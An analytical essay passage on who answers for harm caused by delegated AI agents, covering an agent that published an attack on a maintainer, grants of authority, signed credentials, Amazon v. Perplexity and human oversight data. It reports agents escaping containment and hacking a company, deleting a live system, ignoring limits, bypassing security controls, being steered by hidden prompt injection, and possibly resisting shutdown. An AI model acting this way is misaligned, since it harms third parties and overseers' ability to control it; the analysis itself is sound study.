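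The agent's developer might have had more warning than the shop manager. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* points out that no human directed each of its roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. The harm was of the same kind as the task, so it is easy to trace responsibility to the people who set up the test. A developer who knows about that incident can't call the courier's loss unforeseeable as readily as the shop manager can. Publicity also warns operators. Shambaugh described the attack on him as the first of its kind, and anyone who copied the set-up a month later would have had less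 excuse.

### Releasing something unpredictable

An AI agent's unpredictability can also count against a person who offers it as an excuse. Someone who knows that an agent may behave unexpectedly and deploys it anyway has full control over that decision. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project an experiment, which suggests the operator knew the outcome was uncertain. The risk fell partly on volunteers who had not agreed to take part.

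But people often act without knowing exactly what will follow. A shop that hires a clerk can't know everything the clerk will say to customers. Taking such a risk is wrong only if the risk is too large for its purpose or the person skips reasonable precautions, so this reply identifies a choice to judge but doesn't show that the choice was bad. If the shop manager tests the refund agent, sets a sensible limit and corrects mistakes promptly, an occasional wrong payment may simply be an accident. Danaher summarises a similar view held by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who thinks that where no human or machine is a suitable target for blame, the demand for a culprit is mistaken, so there is no responsibility gap to fill.

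The operator has a weaker defence than the manager, because the missing precautions would have taken little effort. *No One to Blame* (2026) notes that events moved from the code submission to the published attack too fast for any human overseer to intervene. That was true only because the operator had chosen not to review posts. A rule that held posts for approval would have worked at any speed, and its only drawback would have been a delay in publishing them.

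Speed doesn't explain the operator's inaction over the next six days either. Once the agent had reported the complaints, the operator knew that something had gone wrong and could have read the post, taken it down or switched the agent off. The operator was doing almost none of the work by then but had plenty of control. Failing to act is probably the clearest thing they have to answer for, and holding them responsible for it doesn't require tracing it back to an earlier choice.

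### Blame for the set-up and blame for the harm

Suppose a second operator used the same software and personality file, but nobody rejected that agent's code and it attacked no one. The two operators were equally careless. If blame depends only on what people chose and could have known, they deserve equal blame for the set-up, and the attack on Shambaugh adds nothing to the first operator's share. Someone who takes this view can blame the first operator for giving the agent authority but not for the attack.

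That leaves something out, since the first operator owes Shambaugh an apology and the second doesn't. One way to reconcile the two thoughts is to say that the operators are equally blameworthy, but the first is blameworthy for more things. Philosophers disagree about whether this works, as they do about other cases in which two people behave the same way and luck makes the results differ.

Blame for carelessness is usually lighter than blame for malice. A person who wrote the post to shame Shambaugh would have intended the harm, whereas the operator, by their own account, only failed to prevent it. Someone who delegates may therefore deserve less blame than someone who acts directly, as the proportional view holds, but the reason is that they did not intend the harm, rather than that they had a smaller part in the work.

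Carelessness can also become more serious as the AI agent does more. A bad setting applies to every later action, so one lapse can put thousands of people at risk in an afternoon, while someone writing attacks by hand would need years to reach as many.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

People can take on responsibility by accepting a role. A ship's captain answers for the crew's mistakes, including some the captain could not have prevented. Danaher describes a related proposal by Sven Nyholm, who compares AI systems to people working under someone's supervision and direction. A supervisor can be responsible for what subordinates do without controlling the immediate causes of their actions.

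It is less clear how much an agreement can achieve by itself. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under their command do. Maximilian Kiener rejects this in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), but argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after it has happened. Kiener's view is more plausible, because a promise can create a duty to explain, apologise or pay, but it can't make a careful person careless. If it could, a company could escape blame by getting an employee to agree to take it.

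Shambaugh says that Matplotlib has its rule about human involvement to reduce the burden on volunteers, but the rule also means that a person can stand behind each contribution. MJ Rathbun's operator avoided that role and later offered what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology. Refusing a role doesn't cancel the ordinary duty to take care, which the operator owed the maintainers with or without any agreement.

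### Why the AI agent does not answer for the rest

If a shop hires a clerk to settle refunds, the clerk can be to blame for a dishonest refund, and the manager may have done nothing wrong. The clerk accepted the job, understood it and could have acted otherwise. An AI agent can't be to blame in the same way. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models lack the agency that moral responsibility requires, because they generate text from probabilities and do not commit themselves to anything.

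That conclusion depends on a particular theory of agency. *Accountability Asymmetry* reaches a narrower one without taking a position on whether AI systems are conscious or have moral status. A clerk considering a dishonest refund knows they could lose their job for it, and this knowledge can change the decision. An AI agent has no such stake, even if it can predict the consequences. Designers could try to give an AI agent a strong interest in staying in operation, but the agent might then hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

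Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes four ways in which delegating to software differs from delegating to people:

- A colleague who approves a change has professional and legal duties and may face questions or sanctions. An AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for that.
- People work at a pace that meetings, sign-offs and audits can match, while AI agents can produce far more than reviewers can read.
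- Outsiders can steer an AI agent through the text it reads. A customer could hide an instruction to pay in a refund request.
- People often say when they are unsure. AI systems tend to sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds.

Giving a task to an AI agent instead of a clerk changes what the manager has to do to be careful, but it doesn't transfer the clerk's blame to the manager. A manager can rely to some extent on a clerk's conscience, fear of dismissal and willingness to ask. With an AI agent, the manager has to provide limits and checks instead, so the same task calls for more care at the start.

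MJ Rathbun's account posted a comment disputing that its operator was responsible. According to the comment, a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, while an operator can do little beyond adding a note to an agent's instructions. But the operator could stop the agent at any moment, without notice or a hearing, which is more power than most employers have over their staff.

Some people may still get angry at the agent. One family of theories, which Oimann and Tollon trace to the philosopher Peter Strawson, holds that our practices of holding one another responsible, including such reactions, determine who is responsible. Other theories treat resentment as a guide to independent facts, such as whether someone had control. Oimann and Tollon found that the believers in responsibility gaps whom they reviewed all assume a theory of the second kind. But even Strawson's followers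 usually require that the reaction be fitting. Small children would not become responsible if most people started blaming them, and neither would an AI agent if many readers were angry at it.

A few philosophers are more open to the idea that machines can be responsible. Danaher cites Christian List, who argues that some AI systems may resemble group agents such as companies and could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company has assets to lose and officers who can explain its decisions, and MJ Rathbun had neither.

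### Welcome gaps and crowded ones

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He begins with tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. A doctor who has time to save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, wrongs one of them either way. People facing such a choice can tell themselves that it isn't tragic, make it and live with the burden, or hand it to someone or something else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine could relieve everyone if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

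He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he concedes that some machines make the burden heavier. Someone still has to decide what the machine should weigh, such as whether age should count, and that decision can be just as tragic. The argument also doesn't apply to most uses of AI agents. A wrong refund doesn't involve a tragic choice, and no competing duty forced MJ Rathbun's operator to let the agent publish posts the operator hadn't read.

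Kiener argues nearly the opposite in *AI and Responsibility*. He thinks many people are usually responsible, and the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. The matplotlib case fits this description quite well. The operator chose the task and gave up review. OpenClaw's developers supplied a default personality file in which they told the agent to "have opinions" and invited it to update the file. The companies behind the language models may have had a part too, although the operator switched between several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

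When several people contribute to a harm, the most convenient one may take all the blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, discuss an outage in December 2025 that began when Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a small defect. Relying largely on secondary sources, they report that Amazon called it "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon also required two people to approve such changes, but had not extended that rule to AI agents. The engineer's permissions and the limits of the rule were both human choices, so explaining the outage by either one alone leaves out someone who contributed to it.

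Having many people responsible doesn't help a victim who can't find any of them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI agent's owner may hide behind shell companies, or die while the agent keeps running. MJ Rathbun's operator is morally responsible for at least the decision to leave the agent running, but stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Shambaugh could ask the operator to shut the agent down, but he couldn't make them explain why they had waited six days.

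## Granting authority to an agent

MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent what to work on and gave it its own accounts, but apparently set no rules about naming people in posts or about when it had to stop and ask. If responsibility shifts to the terms on which people authorise AI agents, the operator must answer mainly for gaps like these. To judge them, we need to know what a grant of authority should contain and how to establish afterwards what a particular grant contained.

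### The parts of a grant

A full grant of authority specifies seven things: its purpose, which data and tools the agent may use, what limits apply to its spending and actions, how long the authority lasts, when the agent must stop and ask, whether it may pass work on, and how the principal can take the authority back. The shop manager in the refund example specified some of these and left others open.

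| Part | What the manager decided | What the manager left open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests under the return policy | Whether the agent may pay more than the policy requires to calm an angry customer |
| Data and tools | Messages, orders, delivery records, payments | Whether a refund can go to someone other than the customer who placed the order |
| Limits | $200 per refund | A total per day or per customer |
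| Duration | Nothing | When the grant ends or comes up for review |
| Stopping and asking | Requests above $200 go to the manager | What to do when records conflict or two customers match |
| Passing work on | Nothing | Whether the agent may send customers' photographs to another AI system |
| Revocation | The manager can disconnect the agent | Who can do so when the manager is away |

The missing daily total could cost the most. The maximum of $60,000 a month assumed 300 requests, but the grant doesn't limit the number of requests. A fraudster who files 1,000 false claims overnight could collect $200,000 without any payment exceeding the limit. A customer who wants $600 could ask for $200 three times. A daily total of $1,000 would cap the overnight loss at that amount, though some honest customers would have to wait after a busy sale. The manager may have good reasons to choose a different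 figure, but oversight is a poor reason to omit a total, since adding one takes a single line.

Two other gaps let the $180 go to the wrong customer. A payment tool that blocked any refund unless the order belonged to the person asking would have prevented the mistake. An instruction to ask the manager whenever two customers match might also have prevented it, but only if the agent noticed the second customer.

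When a grant of authority has no end date, the harm builds up slowly. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 in June and nobody updates the agent, it will keep paying claims under the 60-day policy. Letting the agent pass work to others also creates duties to people the manager never considered. An agent that sends a photograph of a torn coat to an outside image-checking service may send the customer's name and address with it, and the shop has to explain that to the customer. If the service received its own key to the shop's records, it will still have access after the shop disconnects the refund agent.

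A manager is not at fault for every gap. Falcone and Castelfranchi's point about local knowledge applies here, because a manager who could foresee every case would hardly need an agent with any discretion. The moral test for tracing, whether the manager could have seen enough to take a particular precaution, also works for omissions. The manager could easily have foreseen the need for the daily total, but not for a rule against crashing the courier's network.

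### What an agent can do and what it may do

Suppose the payment company's standard key allows refunds of up to $5,000, and the $200 limit appears only in the agent's written instructions. The agent can then refund more than it is authorized to. The limit works only as long as the agent follows its instructions, and a customer might get around it by hiding a command in a refund request. A limit set in the payment system would block larger refunds even if the agent tried to issue them.

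Users often report that AI agents ignore written limits. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models, and found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled a task. The researchers sorted these into 23 kinds. Breaches of an explicit instruction made up 13 per cent, second only to agents running on without making progress. Another 7.5 per cent were about agents doing work outside the task, and 4.2 per cent were about agents taking serious or hard-to-reverse actions without asking. These figures are shares of complaints, mostly about programming, and don't measure how often agents fail.

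If a shop manager's AI agent pays out $4,000 against its instructions, the manager can fairly say they forbade it, but they still have to explain why the agent was able to do it. Whether the payment legally binds the shop is a separate question.

Trouble can also start when an agent has permission to finish a task but lacks the means. In 1.3 per cent of the Reddit accounts, the agent got past or switched off a security control to carry on. A grant of authority should therefore cover what the agent does when something blocks it. A refund agent should nearly always stop and tell the manager.

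### Recording and enforcing the terms

One way to limit an agent to what it has permission to do is to record that permission in a signed credential, a digital document that other systems can check before they act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that tie each AI agent to a human principal for a limited time. The credentials rely on digital signatures. Each party has a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can publish. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, and the check fails if the document has changed since it was signed.

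For the refund agent, such a system could work like this:

1. The agent's owner creates a pair of keys for it and registers the public key under an identifier, so that other systems can tell this agent from identical copies.
2. The shop writes a credential that names the shop, the agent, the permission (refunds on the shop's own orders), the limits ($200 each and $1,000 a day) and an end date. It signs the credential with its private key.
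3. When the agent wants to make a payment, it attaches the credential to the request and signs the request with its own key.
4. The payment system checks both signatures, looks up whether the shop has revoked the credential, and compares the request with the permission, limits and date.
5. It then pays or refuses, and stores the request with the credential.

Ramil and colleagues' list of threats includes an agent that uses a permission nobody gave it, spends beyond its budget or carries on after its time is up. The fourth step can catch all of these, but enforcing the budget takes more than checking a signature. The credential doesn't change as the agent spends, so the payment system has to keep a running total. If the shop uses two payment companies that count separately, the agent could spend $1,000 a day through each.

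The keys also don't guarantee that the agent is still the one the manager tested. A supplier can replace the model behind it without changing the keys. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the model and a record of its usual performance, so that a payment system could detect the swap. They prove that the design detects tampering and enforces time limits, under stated assumptions about the cryptography and the surrounding system, but this doesn't protect a shop that writes the wrong limit into the credential.

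Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates for purchases. Suppose the manager also wants an AI agent to buy 500 boxes for posting coats. If the manager is present, the agent fills a cart with boxes, and the seller signs the cart to confirm its contents and price. The manager then approves it by signing a Cart Mandate. The manager has agreed to one particular purchase, much as at an ordinary checkout.

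If the manager won't be there, they sign an Intent Mandate beforehand that describes the purchase, such as "500 boxes for winter coats, at most $300, before Friday". The agent then decides which offer meets the conditions and can complete the purchase itself. A separate Payment Mandate shows the bank and the card network that an AI agent took part and whether a person was present.

### What a signed record can prove

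If the purchase goes wrong, the Intent Mandate is strong evidence of the terms. Someone with the manager's key signed them, nobody has altered them since, and a price of $295 was within the limit. It is weaker evidence that the manager read the terms, or that the manager was the one holding the phone, since an assistant might know the code.

A signed instruction can't settle whether vague wording covered what the agent did. Say a manager signs an instruction to buy "boxes for winter coats", and the agent buys 500 gift boxes that are big enough for a folded coat but tear in the post. The purchase passes every automatic check. The manager thinks the instruction obviously meant boxes that would survive delivery, and the seller points out that a winter coat fits in them. The signature proves which words the manager used, but the dispute is about what they meant. A field for the strength of the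 cardboard would have prevented this dispute, but the next one might be about size or colour, and specifying everything could take the manager as much work as buying the boxes without an agent.

Records can also count against the person who signed them. If the manager had signed the refund agent's original terms, the record would show a limit of $200 and no daily total, and the manager couldn't later claim to have set a daily total. The business owner or a court could then focus on whether leaving it out was careless, though they would still have to decide that themselves.

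### Duties that follow the decision to delegate

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue that legal duties should attach to the choice to delegate. They observe that most legal rules assume a person approved or carried out an action and can explain why. When an AI agent does the work, harm tends to come from several weaknesses together, such as poor data, overly broad authority, ambiguous instructions and weak rules about when the agent should ask, rather than from one defective step. Someone looking for the human who took the last step may find nobody, or a person who was involved only in name.

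Artzt and deVadoss argue that an organisation should take on duties when it chooses to let an agent act without prior review. It should fix the agent's authority in advance, and where several parties are involved, they should agree explicitly who is responsible for what. Artzt and deVadoss also want human review above set thresholds, with a higher standard where jobs, housing, health care or similar interests are at stake.

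This is close to the reverse of the proportional view. An organisation that hands over more steps without review has more authority to define, so its duties increase as it does less of the work. The argument is persuasive about care, because the organisation makes the choice before any harm occurs and usually has time to think about it. It is less convincing about agreements between the parties, because an explicit division of responsibility may be unfair. For example, a large software company can write standard terms that leave a small shop responsible for everything.

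The limits on an agent's authority should depend on the task. In Google DeepMind's framework for delegation, Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation. Drafting the email or flagging the database entry needs less control. They call one such control a "liability firebreak", roughly a point at which someone has to settle who answers for what follows. Agents can have more freedom on tasks whose results are easy to check, while tasks that depend on taste or preference need a person to supply the standard.

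A refund involves several kinds of steps. Matching a message to an order is easy to check, so the agent can do it alone if the payment tool confirms the match. Sending the money is hard to undo, so it needs the caps. Deciding whether a coat is "badly" torn takes some judgement, so the manager may want to see the first few cases before letting the agent decide.

Tomašev and colleagues also explain why an agent's right to pass work on needs attention. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without question. This zone is wide for present AI systems, which generally comply unless a request breaks a safety rule. Suppose a return policy covers only damage that happened before delivery. The refund agent asks the image service whether a coat is torn, the service answers yes, and the agent pays for a tear that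 the customer's dog made. Each system did what it was asked, but neither checked when the tear happened. Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI agents challenge ambiguous requests or take them to a person. Agents can also do this too often, and Mittal and colleagues count needless requests for permission as a failure.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority put similar ideas into official guidance in January 2026, when it published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment. It also advises them to test the agent, control which services it can reach, define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, and give users the information and training they need to meet their own responsibilities. The framework describes good practice, but following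 it is voluntary, so it does not create the legal duties that Artzt and deVadoss have in mind. A court or a business owner could still use it to judge whether a manager's grant of authority was reasonable.

### What users notice and what they keep

All these proposals rely on principals to set terms carefully, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. After their Reddit analysis, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 heavy users of AI agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios about five of 23 kinds of failure. Participants generally expected the more serious kinds to be harder to notice; the correlation between rated seriousness and expected ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 kinds. Bypassing a security control had the highest average seriousness rating, 4.2 out of 5. The survey didn't test what participants would actually catch, but their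 expectations are a reason to set limits in advance instead of counting on someone to spot the problem.

Participants also described how they had responded, or would respond, to each failure. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it leaned towards rewriting the instructions or checking the work themselves. Experience may have taught them what is practical, but it also led many of them to rely on instructions, which an agent can ignore.

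People care whether an agent exceeds its authority, even when the result is good. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and others on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted delegating when an agent had gone beyond what they meant to authorise, although they rated the final output a success. A grant of authority therefore marks which decisions the principal wanted to make themselves, as well as preventing bad outcomes.

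Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults to consider nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and rate how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The answer was "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of cases and "none" in 16 per cent. People were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32 per cent of answers were "none". Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for trust and other factors, so people may be deciding how much work to hand over without thinking much about the data that goes with it.

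Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI system should do the task. In 48 per cent of the usable answers they asked it to carry out the work, in 66 per cent they asked for help or suggestions, and in about a quarter they asked for both. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

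Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy" and describe it as common, yet only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. The figure is hard to interpret because the question was about how the AI system should work, and many people may have taken their own final say for granted. A principal who takes it for granted is likely to leave it out when granting authority, and the agent will then confirm the appointment without asking.

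### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage depends on the difference between what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do. After the *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, Amazon attributed it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

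"Misconfigured" implies that the engineer's access was broader than Amazon intended. That access let Kiro delete a system that, as far as is known, nobody had asked it to delete. If duties come with the decision to delegate, this explanation doesn't clear Amazon, because the fault lies in the access granted, and the company decides how its engineers get access and what approval they need. "User error" suggests that the engineer alone was at fault, which would be fair only if the engineer had set those permissions or knew how far they went.

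Broad access is dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but it carries more risk when an AI agent uses it, because an engineer fixing a small defect by hand would be very unlikely to delete the whole system. Anyone who gives an agent a person's permissions unchanged is still choosing how much authority to grant. Amazon seems to have accepted part of this, since it later required a second person to review access to live systems.

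### Amazon v. Perplexity

A principal can't hand over authority that they don't have. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had not agreed to this, although the users had, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

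An earlier case favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon while Amazon's lawsuit continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever permission the user had given.

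The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges reasoned that when a user sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026), so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. The court therefore didn't have to decide that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal.

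The result depends a good deal on how the assistant works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees with the court that users operate the tool. Someone could put more weight on the fact that the instructions come from Perplexity. If an assistant connected to Amazon directly from its developer's servers, it would be even harder to describe the connection as the user's own access.

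The decision protects the developer by treating the user as the one who acted. The same reasoning could make a customer answer for an AI agent's visits to a shop that had barred the agent. But the decision came at a preliminary stage and concerned the meaning of "access" in hacking laws, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for a wrong order.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, having just blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This is consistent with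 the August ruling. If the user is the one visiting the shop, giving an AI agent permission doesn't cancel the user's promises to the shop.

Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A signed credential could show which agent was visiting and for whom without a shared password, but it would also make the agent easier to block. Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity has argued Amazon wants to keep out AI agents because they don't look at advertising.

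The case is still open. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The judge's ruling doesn't mean that Perplexity broke the law. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's assistant because it considered users, not Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon's computers, not because a user's permission was enough by itself. The ruling hasn't stopped Amazon from blocking Muse. Anyone who sends an AI agent to a site like Amazon should tell it to stop if the site refuses it, because an agent that looks for a way round the block does so on that person's behalf.

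## Supervising the agent and explaining what it did

A principal who has set limits on an AI agent can also supervise it, mainly by approving each action before it happens, checking a sample of actions, watching the agent while able to stop it, or reviewing its work afterwards. What the principal can answer for depends on which of these they do.

| Method | What the manager can do | What the manager can answer for |
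|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Refuse a payment before it goes out | Each payment they had a fair chance to examine |
| Checking a sample | Find faults that keep recurring | The size of the sample and the response to any fault in it |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Halt the agent partway through a task | What would set off an alarm, and how fast they reacted |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reverse some payments and change the agent's terms | How soon they looked, and what they did next |

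If the manager approves each payment, each one is again their own act, as it would be with a chatbot. If the $180 goes to the wrong customer when both surnames were on the screen, the manager has to explain why they approved it. A manager who checks only a sample can't explain a payment outside it, but can explain why they checked one in a hundred and what they did about the mistakes they found.

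### Review at scale

Suppose a large retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, so the retailer would need more than ten people doing nothing else for eight hours a day. The shop in the refund example gets only 300 requests a month, so its manager could check every refund in two and a half hours. Lack of time may excuse the retailer's staff for not checking each action, but it would hardly excuse the shop manager.

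If the retailer checks 100 actions a day at random, the work takes 50 minutes. If one action in 200 is faulty, the sample has a 39 per cent chance of including a faulty action on any given day and a 97 per cent chance over a week. But each particular faulty action has only a 1 per cent chance of being checked. Sampling is therefore good at finding faults that repeat, such as applying an out-of-date return policy, but nearly useless for stopping a single disastrous payment. Preventing that requires approval or a limit set in advance.

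Organisations can also keep up with the volume of actions by checking each one faster. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites a claim-review system at Cigna, an American health insurer, that reportedly let company doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could get through the retailer's 10,000 actions in three hours and twenty minutes, but couldn't explain any of them. The article suggests asking who would review the extra decisions, and who could stop the system, if use of an AI system grew a hundredfold.

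AI companies increasingly use other AI systems to review their agents' work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this volume forces reviewers either to approve work without examining it or to hand the review to more AI agents. A company could also run fewer agents, but competition makes that unattractive. People who rely on automated monitors can still answer for what the monitors look for and how well they have been tested.

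### How people supervise in practice

The best public data on supervision come from companies that sell AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

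Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, rising from 5 per cent of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among those with more experience. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more help. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

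On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

People asked to approve each action rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting, which suggests that they pay more attention to a single decision about the whole task than to repeated decisions about details.

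Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the checker let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have helped very little.

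The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was making its own checker the default in place of user approval on several paid plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers were more alert. Its human-in-the-loop group approved 40 per cent of the prompts in which an agent went beyond its task. In an early sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither gives a general rate at which people catch mistakes.

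Some approval prompts give the reviewer almost no information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but the person who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

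The usual alternative to prompts is an automated reviewer, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents may have little or no control over it. Some developers offer better forms of approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon Web Services lets a person either confirm an action or take back control and edit its details before it runs. For a refund, the second option would let the manager correct the customer's name instead of only approving or refusing the payment.

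Research on driving suggests that accepting responsibility doesn't make someone a better supervisor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of when drivers would take back control of a self-driving car. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. They generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to intervene. The study measured intentions, and people may behave differently in an emergency. Still, signing a form to accept responsibility for a refund agent doesn't make a manager more likely to notice a wrong payment.

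### What usage data leave out

A log can record that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the prompt. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust, and any permission system that learns from past approvals could wrongly start asking for approval less often.

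Anthropic's data have further gaps. The company estimates that 73 per cent of the actions on its developer interface involve a human in some way, but this is an upper limit, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also can't reliably link actions on this interface into a single task, or tell whether an agent's financial trade was real or part of a test.

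The data also don't show whether an interruption prevented any harm. They cover one company's models. The evidence on experienced users comes mostly from programmers, who can often run the agent's code to see if it works, whereas a manager can't test a refund that way.

### Moral crumple zones

A supervisor with little control over an agent can still take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

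One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a pipe whose blockage helped start the accident.

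The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is harder to judge. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. All 228 people on board died. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and the stall warning came back whenever they began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had started replacing the part, though not on this plane.

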